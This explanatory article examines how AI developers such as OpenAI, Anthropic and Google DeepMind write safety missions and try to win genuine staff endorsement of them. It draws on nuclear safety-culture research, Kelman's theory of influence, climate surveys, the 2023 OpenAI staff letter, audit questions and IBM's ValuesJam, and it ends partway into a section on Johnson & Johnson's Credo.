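# How AI developers build shared safety missions that staff genuinely endorse

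## What a safety mission is and which AI companies have one

A safety mission is a written statement of what an organisation aims to protect and what it will give up to protect it. It covers purpose and principles rather than the rules that staff apply from day to day. Staff learn little from a declaration that their company wants its products to do good unless they also know what gives way when safety conflicts with a deadline or a sale. The nuclear industry has a model for this. *Safety Culture* (1991), a report by a group of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency, asks plant operators to give all their staff a policy statement that ranks nuclear safety first, if necessary above the demands of production and project schedules.

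The charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the clearest example of a safety mission among AI companies. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it if that rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

### Frameworks, codes and specifications

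People easily confuse a safety mission with a company's other documents, especially its safety framework. The framework is an operating policy for severe risks that sets out what the company tests its models for, what safeguards it requires, and who decides. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not release a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with a published framework. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework.

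A code of conduct governs how employees behave towards the company and one another. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a whistleblowing and anti-retaliation policy that gives employees a way to report problems. An employee can follow every rule in a code of conduct without having any view about what the company is for.

A mission is meant for the people who build an AI, unlike a specification of model behaviour, which describes how the AI should act. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution, which can blur the difference. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the company's intentions for the model's values and behaviour, and Anthropic uses the text in training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) opens with the company's mission, but OpenAI's commentary on the document explains that benefiting humanity is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The models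 should instead follow a chain of command, made up of the specification and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users, even where some people would dislike the result. Staff have no such chain of command for deciding what the mission requires of them.

### What the main companies say they are for

A frontier AI company is one that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, and Meta and SpaceXAI compete with them.

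OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In April 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, attached five principles to the mission in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The company repeated both the mission and the principles in its public policy agenda that June (OpenAI, 2026). Most of Altman's text is about spreading the benefits of AI widely, but two passages discuss what the company might give up. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", and he can imagine trading some of the users' freedom for more resilience. Unlike OpenAI's charter, neither passage specifies a condition that would trigger the sacrifice.

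Anthropic describes its mission as ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI, and on its homepage as securing the technology's benefits and mitigating its risks. The last of the seven values in Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* is "Put the mission first", and the company calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions". That gives the mission priority over competing goals but doesn't specify those goals or how much of them the company would give up. The prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026, ahead of its public share sale, is no more specific. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the capitalised phrase "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in the prospectus's 318 pages, alongside a warning that the company may not achieve it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus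 as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This may be partly because a prospectus is written for investors.

Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory Google formed by merging its Brain team with DeepMind, describes its mission in *Finding humour in AI* as building AI "responsibly to benefit humanity", and links this to cultivating a particular internal culture. Elsewhere on its site, it says it wants to build the next generation of AI systems safely, but does not say there what it would sacrifice to do so.

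The other two companies describe technology they want to build. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff in a memo obtained by Fortune (2025) that the company's vision was "personal superintelligence for everyone". SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX that makes the Grok chatbot, states in *Understand the Universe* that its mission is to build AI tools that help researchers solve complex problems and develop new technologies.

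By the definition above, OpenAI has a safety mission in its charter, Anthropic has most of one, and Google DeepMind has the first half. Meta and SpaceXAI have a purpose but not a safety mission. This is a judgement about the companies' texts, not about how safely they work. A company can bind itself to procedures for severe risks without telling its staff that safety is the reason it exists. In the framework that METR examined, for example, Meta commits to stop developing a model that reaches the critical risk threshold if the company cannot mitigate the danger, which is a larger sacrifice than anything in its statement of purpose. SpaceXAI also had a framework when it was called xAI.

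A company's legal form adds a little to its safety mission. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which pledge to balance shareholders' interests with a public good. Directors of such companies must weigh the public good but have wide latitude in how they measure it. xAI also began as a public benefit corporation but had dropped the status by May 2024, according to Quartz. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that such a pledge is really tested when the public benefit becomes costly (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Boston 25 News).

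### Safety culture and safety climate

The idea that a dangerous industry needs more than good rules can be traced to the April 1986 reactor explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, the expert panel behind the 1991 report, introduced the term "safety culture" in its summary of the review meeting that followed. Energoatom, the company that runs Ukraine's nuclear plants, still says on its *Safety culture* page that the agency identified the lack of such a culture as the cause of the accident.

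The term "safety culture" became popular before anyone had clearly defined it, and the panel wrote the 1991 report partly to provide a definition. It defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which establish that "as an overriding priority" nuclear safety issues get the attention that their significance warrants. More generally, a safety culture is the shared assumptions and habits that shape how an organisation deals with danger. The panel divided it into a framework, for which management is responsible, and the response of staff at all levels to that framework. The panel also expected every organisation to say that it already fit the description, which would make a culture hard to assess from outside, so it added long lists of questions about visible practice.

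It objected to relying on procedures because people can follow them mechanically, completing each step and still missing what the step is meant to catch. Eleven years later, in the IAEA's *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture* (2002), the same advisory group added that staff who do not understand why a rule exists stop valuing it and begin to take shortcuts. The first shortcuts may involve minor requirements, but the habit spreads until people no longer treat even the vital procedures as untouchable.

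The 2002 report also says that organisations develop in three stages. At first they treat safety as compliance with external rules, and staff regard it as management's business. Then they adopt safety goals of their own, usually with a vision or mission statement and a system of targets. In the last stage the staff fully share the vision, and a large proportion of them work actively to improve safety. The second stage is directly relevant to AI companies. Many organisations reach it by imposing the statement on their workers with little consultation, which can raise awareness, but "it does not of itself gain commitment". The advisory group observed that most people are good at noticing when fine words don't match reality.

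The three stages come from an earlier IAEA safety report, and the paper calls its account of them simple and idealised. In practice the stages overlap, and some parts of an organisation may be ahead of others. The paper also warns against neglecting the earlier stages on the way to the last. An organisation that wants a shared vision still needs the engineering and the habit of compliance, so endorsement adds to rules rather than replacing them.

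Methods of measurement came from a separate line of research that began before Chernobyl. In 1980 the psychologist Dov Zohar published a 40-item questionnaire on safety climate, with results from workers in 20 industrial organisations in Israel. He used the term to mean employees' perceptions of how important safe working really is in their workplace. Judge, Mosher and Simpson, in *Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis to Identify Factors Influencing Safety Climate*, credit the study with the first formal definition of the term. Workers in the same company tended to agree with one another, which lets researchers describe a company's climate and not just individual opinions. Companies with higher average scores also tended to have safety programmes that safety inspectors judged more effective. The most important perceptions were of managers' real attitudes to safety and of how much safety mattered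 in the ordinary production process.

The correlation does not show that a good safety climate makes a programme effective, since an effective programme could equally improve the climate. The study also measured effectiveness by inspectors' ratings rather than accident counts. But it gave researchers a way to compare what an organisation declares with what its staff believe. Climate is easier to study than culture because a survey can capture it at a given moment, whereas culture includes assumptions that people may never put into words.

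### Why AI companies are a hard case

The AI risk researcher David Manheim has argued that AI development lacks most of the conditions under which other industries developed safety cultures. A safety culture usually requires agreement about what the dangers are, which AI researchers do not have. People stay careful when they live with a hazard or suffer from its failures themselves, whereas the worst risks of AI are rare, lie mostly in the future and fall largely on others. Older industries also maintain safe habits through checklists and drills for present dangers, but it is hard to drill for a danger that nobody has yet met. The AI field inherited a norm of openness from academia, where few researchers expect their work to do harm, and a preference for speed from start-ups. Airlines and nuclear operators know that a safety problem would stop everything, but Manheim sees no such understanding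 in AI companies. In his view, they neither put safety before profit nor hire people for their concern with it, and without such people audits and standards become box-ticking.

Parts of this case have weakened. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared specify when or how often the company must evaluate its models, which gives staff something like a routine. Manheim himself hoped that audits, deliberate attempts to make systems fail, and systematic searches for future risks could serve some of the purposes that drills serve elsewhere. The point about disagreement holds up better, because the frameworks cover different risks. Meta's covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Cohere's deals partly with discriminatory outputs. The nuclear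 precedent is not entirely encouraging either, since that industry developed its concept of safety culture in response to a catastrophe.

Rules also cover fewer situations in AI than in a power station. OpenAI's framework relies on phrases such as "sufficiently minimize", and somebody has to decide what is sufficient, often for a model unlike any before it. If an engineer notices a strange result two days before a release, in a category of risk that the framework does not track, no procedure requires the engineer to raise it. Someone who endorses the mission, holding it for reasons they accept as their own, has a reason to speak up anyway, while someone who acts safely only because of rewards, penalties or supervision has little. It therefore matters how a company could bring its staff to endorse a safety mission, and whether drafting it with them and publishing it would help.

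Two features of frontier AI companies make that difficult. One is that very few people set the commitments. At Anthropic, which had about 5,300 staff in September 2026 according to a prospectus figure cited by thezvi, the seven co-founders jointly control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Anthropic's justification, quoted in a Reuters report that KSL carried as *Who controls powerful AI?*, is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". However, an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of the board, although one of those directors also needs the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control. Employees also hold a class of shares with votes on certain special questions. None of this lets ordinary researchers help write the mission. The other feature is that the stated mission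 can change. Fortune (2026) reported that the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings changed six times in nine years.

Researchers can also change employers easily. Fortune (2025) reported in July 2025 that Meta had made offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars to attract leading researchers from OpenAI, Google, Apple and Anthropic. Researchers can leave for a competitor if they come to doubt the mission, and may leave for money or computing power even if they believe in it. Their replacements come from companies with other missions or none, and took no part in any discussion that produced the mission statement they are now supposed to share.

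## What it means for staff to endorse a mission, and how it is measured

An employee who doesn't believe in a safety mission can follow it as well as one who does. The difference may not show until the company stops checking, a founder leaves or a rival offers better pay. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied the more general question of why people who accept an opinion in public sometimes drop it in private.

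### Compliance, identification and internalisation

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman offered an influential answer. In his doctoral research, he gave seventh-grade pupils a message about comic books that contradicted their views, then asked them to write essays on their own opinions. He used firm instructions and the promise of a reward to push one group to support the message, and left another group much freer. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) recalls that the pupils under pressure conformed more in their essays, but the freer pupils changed their minds more, judging by questionnaires before and after. This was true even of the freer pupils whose essays had argued against the message.

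Kelman came to think the contrast between public and private acceptance was too simple, because some religious converts really do change their beliefs but still depend on other people's support to hold them. He therefore distinguished three ways of accepting influence. In compliance, a person accepts influence to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In identification, they accept it to keep a relationship that is part of how they see themselves, either by meeting a role's expectations or by taking after somebody they admire. In internalisation, the research term for endorsement, they accept an idea because it fits their own values. Kelman's model links each process to a source of power and to the conditions under which its effects appear and fade.

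| Process | What gives the influencer power | When the behaviour appears | When it fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Control over rewards and punishments | When the influencer can observe it | When the person sees that the rewards have changed |
| Identification | Attractiveness | When the relationship is on the person's mind | When the relationship no longer supports the person's self-image |
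| Internalisation | Credibility, meaning expertise and trustworthiness | When the issue touches the person's values | When the person decides that something else would serve those values better |

In *Compliance, Identification, and Internalization*, Kelman (1958) tested the model on first-year students at Morgan State College, a historically black college in Baltimore. Each student heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker ran a foundation that funded the college and could withdraw the money. Another was a student council president, and a third was a historian with expertise on American minorities. The fourth, included for comparison, had none of these advantages.

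The students then filled in three questionnaires. They answered one believing that the speaker would see it. They answered another knowing that he would not, though the situation still reminded them of him. He would not see the last one either, and nothing about the situation brought him to mind. Students who had heard the man with the money shifted towards his view only when they thought he would see their answers. Those who had heard the student leader shifted only while they had him in mind. The historian's listeners kept their new opinion on all three questionnaires.

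Kelman tested one recording on one issue and varied only the source of the speaker's power. He also built the original model for a single one-way message, whereas a company and its staff influence each other for years.

An experiment that Kelman published in 1960 is closer to what a mission statement tries to do. Participants heard a recording in favour of a new programme of science education. For some, Kelman linked support for the programme to groups they looked up to, and opposition to groups they disliked. For others, he explained how the programme would promote personal responsibility, which they valued. The second group's new attitudes depended less on being reminded of the speaker and were more flexible and complex, and participants applied them more readily to other issues. Staff at an AI company need that kind of flexibility when they meet a problem that no rule covers. The result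 suggests that leaders should explain how each sacrifice in the mission serves something staff already care about, instead of relying on the prestige of whoever wrote it.

In Kelman's account, other values and the demands of the moment can override internalised behaviour. Such behaviour also varies more from person to person than compliance does, because each person fits the idea into a different set of values. Everyone on a research team could endorse the same mission and still disagree about whether it forbids a particular release.

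### Three engineers

Suppose three engineers test an AI company's models before release. All three report every odd result, even in areas the company's safety framework does not track, and each has delayed a release by doing so. Anna does it because her manager reads the test logs and her bonus depends on them. Ben admires the company's founder, who talks about caution constantly, and wants to be an engineer the founder would respect. Carla has read the mission and agrees that the company should give up speed for safety, and she would think so even if she worked somewhere else.

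When the manager stops reading the logs, Anna files fewer reports, probably starting with the ones that would take her an evening, while Ben and Carla carry on as before. When the founder later leaves, Carla still files her reports. Ben may leave too, or he may stay and start to imitate the successor, in which case his standards will depend on how patient the successor is.

Staff can stop agreeing with a mission because the company rewrites it or because they change their minds. If the company rewrote the mission to put speed first, Anna would wait to find out what the new bonus rewards, and Ben would go along with the change if the person he admires defended it. Carla's values would not have changed, so she might keep filing reports, argue against the new text or resign. But if Carla became convinced that a delay would only let a more careless competitor take the lead, she might stop delaying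 releases even though the company had changed nothing.

An employee who endorses the mission therefore needs less supervision, but is also harder to persuade when leaders revise the commitments. A company that wants only the reduced supervision wants something other than endorsement. Real employees have mixed motives, and Kelman's terms describe ways of accepting influence rather than types of people. Anna may care about both safety and her bonus. But as long as the supervision, the founder and the text all stay in place, the engineers' records look identical, and nobody could learn from them what each engineer would do if one of the three were removed.

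### Measuring attachment at work

Charles O'Reilly and Jennifer Chatman applied Kelman's distinctions to organisations in *Organizational Commitment and Psychological Attachment* (1986), which surveyed 82 university employees and 162 students. To measure compliance, they asked whether people saw any reason to make an extra effort without a reward. For identification they asked about pride in belonging, and for internalisation they asked whether people shared the organisation's values.

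People who scored higher on identification or internalisation did more helpful work outside their formal duties and were less likely to leave. Internalisation also predicted who gave money to a fund-raising campaign. The donations are the most useful result, since giving money takes more commitment than ticking a box to say one shares an organisation's values. However, the samples were small, and donating to a university is very different from deciding to hold back a product. The studies also cannot show that the universities instilled the values, since people may have joined or stayed because they already held them.

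Later researchers found it hard to separate the categories. In two samples of Belgian employees (216 and 201 people), internalisation correlated strongly with emotional attachment to the organisation, and both had similar relationships with job satisfaction and the intention to leave. The compliance questions were not very reliable. An AI company that asks its staff whether they are proud of its values could get a high score that mostly reflects how much they like working there.

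### Why people work safely

Safety researchers Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin (2006) measured safety climate, motivation and behaviour at two points in time and compared the results with accident records over five years. When a group as a whole saw safety as a real priority, its members' motivation to work safely tended to rise afterwards. More motivated people later reported safer behaviour, and groups whose behaviour improved then had fewer accidents.

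The order of events makes this better evidence of cause than a single survey. But injuries can also influence climate scores. In 2010 Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted climate scores more strongly than the reverse. A good score may partly reflect a lucky year, which is a particular concern in AI, where the accidents people fear most have not happened. Neal and Griffin also measured how much people valued safety without distinguishing their reasons for valuing it.

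Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, concerns people's reasons for acting. *Enjoyment, values, pressure, or something else*, a thesis on employees' safety behaviour, applies the theory, arguing that researchers need to understand the quality of people's motivation as well as its quantity. The theory places motives on a scale that runs from no motivation, through rewards and penalties, to internal pressure such as guilt, then to a belief that the activity is important, and finally to interest in the activity itself. The theory calls acting on personal importance "identified" motivation. Despite its name, this is close to Kelman's internalisation and has little in common with his identification.

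A project partly funded by WorkSafeBC, British Columbia's workplace safety agency, turned the scale into a 16-question survey covering all five types. The researchers found preliminary evidence that personal safety values and interest in safety activities contribute to people's motivation to work safely. Rewards and rules can also matter. A study of small-business employees found that external, identified and intrinsic motives all helped to explain the link between a company's safety climate and its employees' behaviour, but the employees were surveyed only once, so the results cannot show cause and effect.

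External motives are weakest where disasters are rare. *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking in Helicopter and Small Airplane Operations* explains that a pilot who takes a risk usually lands without trouble, so the pilot has no bad outcome to avoid next time and may well ask what was wrong with flying that way. An AI researcher who skips a test is in much the same position, though the pilot risks being hurt in a crash and the researcher faces no such immediate danger.

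### Mission, leaders and strategy

Employees can be committed to particular people and groups at work as well as to the organisation as a whole. Thomas Becker's *Foci and Bases of Commitment* (1992) found that commitment to top management, to a supervisor and to a work group helped to predict job satisfaction, the intention to quit and prosocial behaviour, beyond what commitment to the organisation predicted. People's motives for commitment, which Becker classified in Kelman's terms, improved the predictions further. A general question about commitment to the company would not measure these separate commitments or the motives for them.

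Endorsing the mission, trusting the leaders and agreeing with the strategy are especially easy to confuse at an AI company. OpenAI's charter contributes to this by adding a strategy to the company's aim: to be effective, OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". An engineer could share the aim but believe that competing at the cutting edge makes it harder to achieve. Another could accept both the aim and the strategy but doubt that the executives would keep to either when it became expensive. A third might trust the executives completely but have no settled view of what the company is for.

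The three attitudes also change for different reasons. A technical result can quickly change someone's view of the strategy without changing what they want AI to achieve, and a scandal can destroy trust in a chief executive among people who still fully endorse the mission. Managers who treat either change as a loss of support for the mission will misunderstand the disagreement. They may also make the opposite mistake and count enthusiasm for a leader as support for the mission.

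### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

OpenAI's staff produced the best-known display of unity at any AI company. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within days, about 745 of some 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. The letter also complained that the directors had told executives that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Altman returned as chief executive in less than a week.

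The meaning of the signatures became a legal issue in 2025, when OpenAI was seeking approval for a new corporate structure. A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to intervene and attributed the staff's support for Altman to their financial stakes in the company. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) described the employees as "dedicated and mission-driven" and called the idea that they had acted solely for money an "outrageous claim". OpenAI saw no reason to doubt that they genuinely supported Altman and its president, Greg Brockman.

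An anonymous former employee who had signed told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that this account was "a blatant lie". OpenAI had been in the middle of a tender offer, in which staff could sell their shares for cash, and people had millions of dollars at stake. Staff had repeatedly discussed, on Slack and in person, how the crisis would affect the sale. According to the former employee, many of them did not really trust Altman even then, but thought they had to either sign or let the company die.

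These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. OpenAI denied that money was the only motive, but the former employee did not claim it was. An employee who thought OpenAI had to survive to carry out its mission had a reason to sign, with or without shares to sell. So did one who admired Altman, wanted the sale to go ahead, or saw that nearby colleagues had all signed. OpenAI's wording also fits trust in leaders better than endorsement of the mission, since OpenAI defended the sincerity of the staff's support for two men.

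Kelman's experiment helps to explain why the signatures are such weak evidence of motives. Staff signed by name, in front of colleagues, and the letter was mainly about the leader's fate. Kelman's students answered one questionnaire under roughly similar conditions, expecting the speaker to see it, and those who complied, identified or internalised could all give the same answers. The staff also never had to carry out their threat to leave. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who wanted to move, which made the threat more believable and gave the signers less to lose.

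The signatures show that nearly all staff, at least publicly, preferred Altman's return to the alternative they faced. They also show that staff could act together within days and that the board had not persuaded them its decision served the mission. They do not show how many would have supported his return in a secret ballot, or if it had meant cancelling the share sale. It is also unclear why roughly 25 people did not sign, since some may have objected and others may have been on leave.

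Better evidence that OpenAI's mission mattered to some of its staff comes from another passage in the company's response to the petition. It quotes a court filing in which former employees called the nonprofit's control of the business "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". This statement is more relevant because it concerns why people joined and stayed, though it came from people who had taken a side in a lawsuit.

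### Questionnaires, interviews and behaviour under cost

A climate questionnaire is the cheapest way to avoid some of these problems, because staff can answer anonymously and researchers can compare teams. But in questionnaires like Zohar's, staff describe their employer's priorities rather than their own. An engineer who endorses the mission might give the company a low climate score because she takes the mission seriously and sees her managers ignoring it. A company that wants to measure both endorsement and climate has to ask about them separately.

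The scores also go out of date. In *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014) say that change in climate over time is understudied, and ask how long a survey result stays related to safety-critical incidents.

A 2004 accident at Snorre A, a Norwegian oil and gas platform in the North Sea, raises a more serious doubt. That November, gas escaped from a well and came up through the seabed beneath the platform. The gas did not ignite and nobody died, but the blowout was one of the most serious incidents in the history of Norway's offshore industry. The platform's workers had taken part in a safety culture survey before the accident. Stian Antonsen's *Safety Culture Assessment: A Mission Impossible?* (2009) compared the survey results with the findings of the investigation that followed.

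The survey had given a largely favourable picture of the platform, but the investigators found poor planning, inadequate risk assessment, breaches of procedure and too little involvement by managers. Antonsen concluded that the two descriptions had very little in common, and he doubted that such surveys can predict whether an organisation is prone to major accidents.

Hindsight probably accounts for part of the gap. Investigators who know that a well has blown out look for failures, and they might find some of the same ones on a platform where nothing has gone wrong. But the workers may also have been describing the rules as they understood them, or thinking of everyday hazards such as falls rather than the control of a well. Some may have stopped noticing shortcuts that everyone took. This last possibility is the hardest to detect with a questionnaire, because people don't report problems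 they regard as normal. For example, if every team at an AI company finishes its safety tests the night before a release, its staff may sincerely say that the company puts safety first.

Interviews can uncover some of this, since an interviewer can ask what happened last time and follow up on a vague answer. But they are slow, and employees may be less frank face to face than on an anonymous form. Investigators often combine interviews with anonymous surveys, as the Baker Panel did when it examined safety at BP's refineries in the United States.

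The most convincing evidence of endorsement is what people do when following the mission means giving something up. The donations O'Reilly and Chatman studied are a mild example. In an AI company, following the mission might mean missing a deadline, quarrelling with a manager or getting a smaller bonus. Such cases are rare, hard to compare and informative mainly about the people who faced them. An engineer who has never had to choose between a release and a safety test may endorse the mission as firmly as one who has. People's reasons for making a sacrifice can also be unclear. A researcher who resigns over safety may have had a better offer, and someone who makes a sacrifice to please an admired leader is identifying with the leader rather than endorsing the mission. Sacrifices are therefore good evidence of endorsement only when the reasons for them are also known.

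### What an auditor could ask

Much of what outsiders know about opinion inside AI companies comes from people who chose to speak out through open letters, resignations and press interviews, and they may not be typical of staff. Ratings of published frameworks assess documents rather than staff opinion. An auditor with access to the company could do better. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors should be able to interview staff and see governance records and information on how a company divides its computing power, with safeguards for secrets. It also proposes that audits cover the whole organisation, including how it makes decisions about safety, instead of examining one model at a time.

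Their proposal does not include a test of endorsement, but the research above suggests some questions for one:

- What would this company give up for safety, and when did it last do so?
- Which of your safety checks would you still make if nobody looked at the results?
- If the chief executive left tomorrow, what would change in how you handle a safety concern?
- What change to the mission would lead you to object, or to leave?
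- Do you agree with the company's strategy for carrying out the mission, and do you trust its leaders to stick to it?

Staff should answer the question about sacrifice without the text in front of them, since anyone can repeat a sentence they have just read. The answers about checks and chief executives are predictions, which people tend to make in their own favour, so an auditor should ask for actual cases and verify them. If several engineers remember that a worrying result delayed a release, the release records should show the delay, and personnel records might show what happened to the person who raised the concern.

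The auditor should choose the interviewees and include former staff, because a company could pick only people who believe in the mission. Breaking down the results by team and length of service would show whether the mission matters to staff who joined after it was written. Given the dispute over the 2023 letter, the auditor should also compare staff who are about to sell shares with those who have none to sell. The auditor would have to avoid publishing figures for groups so small that managers could guess who said what.

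Independent audits have limits too. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels of assurance. Auditors rely more on information from the company at the lower levels, and can rule out significant deception only at the highest. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Executives could coach their staff before an interview, and a favourable result will partly depend on the company's good faith until auditors can see more for themselves.

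It is also an open question how often to repeat the survey. Brundage and colleagues class safety culture among the parts of a company that change slowly, which auditors could assess periodically and again after major events such as a serious incident or a new release. That may be too slow for tracking staff attitudes in companies that are hiring quickly, where a third of the workforce, for example, might have joined since the last survey. A change to the mission or the departure of a founder would also be a good reason to survey staff early, because employees like Ben or Carla may have been relying on the previous mission or on that founder.

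## How missions are drafted with input from many levels

Kelman's work suggests that people hold on to an idea longer when it fits their own values. A company could find out what its staff value by letting them help write the mission. But when a company says it consulted its staff, it may mean that it posted a finished text on the intranet for two weeks, or that it let staff vote the text down.

### Four forms of participation

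Commenting on a draft gives staff the least say. Leaders, or a small team working for them, write a draft, circulate it with a deadline for comments, and decide which comments to use. Some companies ask for comments before drafting, which lets staff raise subjects that leaders had not considered. But leaders still write the text, and nothing obliges them to explain why they ignored an objection.

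In a structured challenge, participants go through the company's existing text and recommend keeping, changing or dropping each clause. They have more say than people who send in comments, because getting rid of the text is an option and everyone in the room hears the objections. However, leaders usually choose who takes part, and they keep the final decision.

In joint drafting, people from several levels of the company write the first version together. They agree on what it has to cover, collect examples, and test the wording on colleagues. The main advantage is that they help choose the topics, since few people will think to comment on release deadlines if a draft never mentions them. But staff outside the drafting group have no more say than in an ordinary round of comments. *Toward collective organisational values*, a case study in the British construction industry, notes a common belief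 that an organisation's values should reflect those its staff hold collectively. A drafting group can achieve this only if its members resemble the rest of the staff or ask them what they think.

A ratification vote gives staff the most say, because together they can reject the text. It works only if leaders agree beforehand to accept the result. But voters can't change the wording, and people who like most of a mission will probably accept a clause they dislike rather than lose the rest. A vote therefore works best after staff have had some influence over the text through one of the other methods.

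This ranking assumes that leaders keep their promises. Staff have little say if they vote on a vague text that the board can rewrite a month later. They would have more say if they could only comment, but leaders answered every objection and changed the text when they had no good answer.

### IBM's ValuesJam

The largest well-known attempt to involve a workforce in writing a company's values took place at IBM in July 2003. IBM had three "basic beliefs" from the time of its first chief executive, Thomas Watson: respect for the individual, the best customer service and excellence. The chief executive in 2003, Sam Palmisano, wrote in that year's annual report that the company had not examined its core values since its founding. He did not believe leaders could dictate something so personal to a modern workforce, so IBM invited all 319,000 employees to discuss the values on its intranet for 72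 hours.

IBM called this kind of event a jam. It consisted of linked discussion boards that were open for a few days, with moderators and software to track the posts. The company later ran jams for other organisations. *Jams* (Kaiserswerth, 2008), a set of slides by the director of IBM's Zurich laboratory, explains how to organise one. The organisers prepare for 12 to 14 weeks by holding workshops and a focus group, settling the questions and recruiting moderators. During the event, participants choose between four forums, each on one question and moderated by senior leaders. Facilitators move the best discussions to a page of "hot ideas". Analysts then spend two or three weeks on the results and write a report with an action plan.

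ValuesJam may have differed in some details, but the general design gives organisers a lot of control over the discussion. They choose the questions beforehand, and during the event their facilitators choose which discussions most people will see. One sample question for a values jam is about which values are "essential to what we need to become". An employee could answer that at length without discussing what the company should refuse to do for money.

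Around 50,000 people took part in ValuesJam, according to Managers and Leaders' *How IBM Crowdsourced Its Own Personality*. That is about 16% of those invited, and probably fewer contributed, since people could log on just to read. The Notre Dame Center for Ethical Leadership's *Refreshing Corporate Values* reports that tens of thousands logged on but only thousands posted or shared their experiences.

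IBM spent the next two months analysing the discussions with text-analysis software. "Trust", "invention", "innovation" and "client" were among the most frequent words. The company then updated each of its old beliefs:

| Old belief | New value |
|---|---|
| The best customer service | Dedication to every client's success |
| Excellence | Innovation that matters, for our company and for the world |
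| Respect for the individual | Trust and personal responsibility in all relationships |

The old and new values may match so neatly because employees wanted to keep what IBM already stood for, in which case the jam confirmed it and modernised the language. Or the executives may have sorted a huge number of comments into the three categories they already had. A list of frequent words doesn't show what people wanted to say about trust or clients, so it can't settle which explanation is right. John Preli, an IBM compliance officer, told the Notre Dame Center for Ethical Leadership that the company had not changed the roots of the tree, only moved it to a larger pot. Palmisano, by contrast, described the result as a grass-roots consensus and a mandate "from an entire workforce", but more than four in five employees did not take part.

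A later jam shows why executives probably did much of the writing. In 2006, IBM invited staff, their families, clients and business partners to suggest uses for its new technologies. MIT Sloan Management Review's *An Inside View of IBM's 'Innovation Jam'* found that the 150,000 participants posted more than 46,000 ideas but seldom built on one another's, and the discussions did not move towards agreement by themselves. One moderator came back after eight hours' sleep and could not tell where the ideas under discussion had come from. After the first phase, about 50 senior executives and professionals spent a week reducing the posts to 31 "Big Ideas". They relied on software that grouped posts by vocabulary and sometimes created meaningless categories, such as one for every post containing the word "meeting". Today's language models could sort the posts far better, but somebody would still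 have to decide which posts should change the mission's text.

Many ValuesJam participants criticised the company, complaining about bureaucracy that got in the way of serving clients, working as a team and trying new ideas. Palmisano called them "brutally honest" and found some of their comments painful to read. After IBM had settled on the values, he asked a senior executive to identify where the company's practices fell short of them. Palmisano printed out the feedback that employees had emailed, a stack about three feet high, read it over a weekend and threw it on the table at the next executive meeting. Managers and Leaders reports that IBM then changed how it set prices, among other things. Executives had already known about these problems but did nothing until the exercise made them hard to ignore.

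Rozek (2004), writing in *As I See It*, a column in the trade publication IT Jungle, thought IBM had done only half the job. He calculated that if employees had spoken one at a time for a minute each, only 4,320 could have had a turn in 72 hours. He knew they had posted simultaneously, which made him wonder who had been listening. His stronger objection was that IBM had never asked when it would sacrifice its new values. The three values do not settle, for example, whether IBM would lose money on a client who needed an unexpected amount of help, or what an accountant should do on discovering a questionable practice.

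The same objection applies to a safety mission. If an AI company held a jam about safety, nearly everyone would write that safety matters, and "safety" would be the most frequent word in the software's analysis. The organisers would learn more by asking staff which release they would have delayed and what the company would have lost by delaying it.

### Johnson & Johnson's Credo challenge

The health-care company Johnson & Johnson already had a Credo that ranked its duties, with its responsibility to doctors, nurses, patients, and mothers and fathers first. Robert Wood Johnson, a member of the founding family, wrote it in 1943. By the 1970s, the company had grown quickly and hired many people who had no part in writing the Credo. James Burke, the company's president, worried that some of them did not see its value as a guide.

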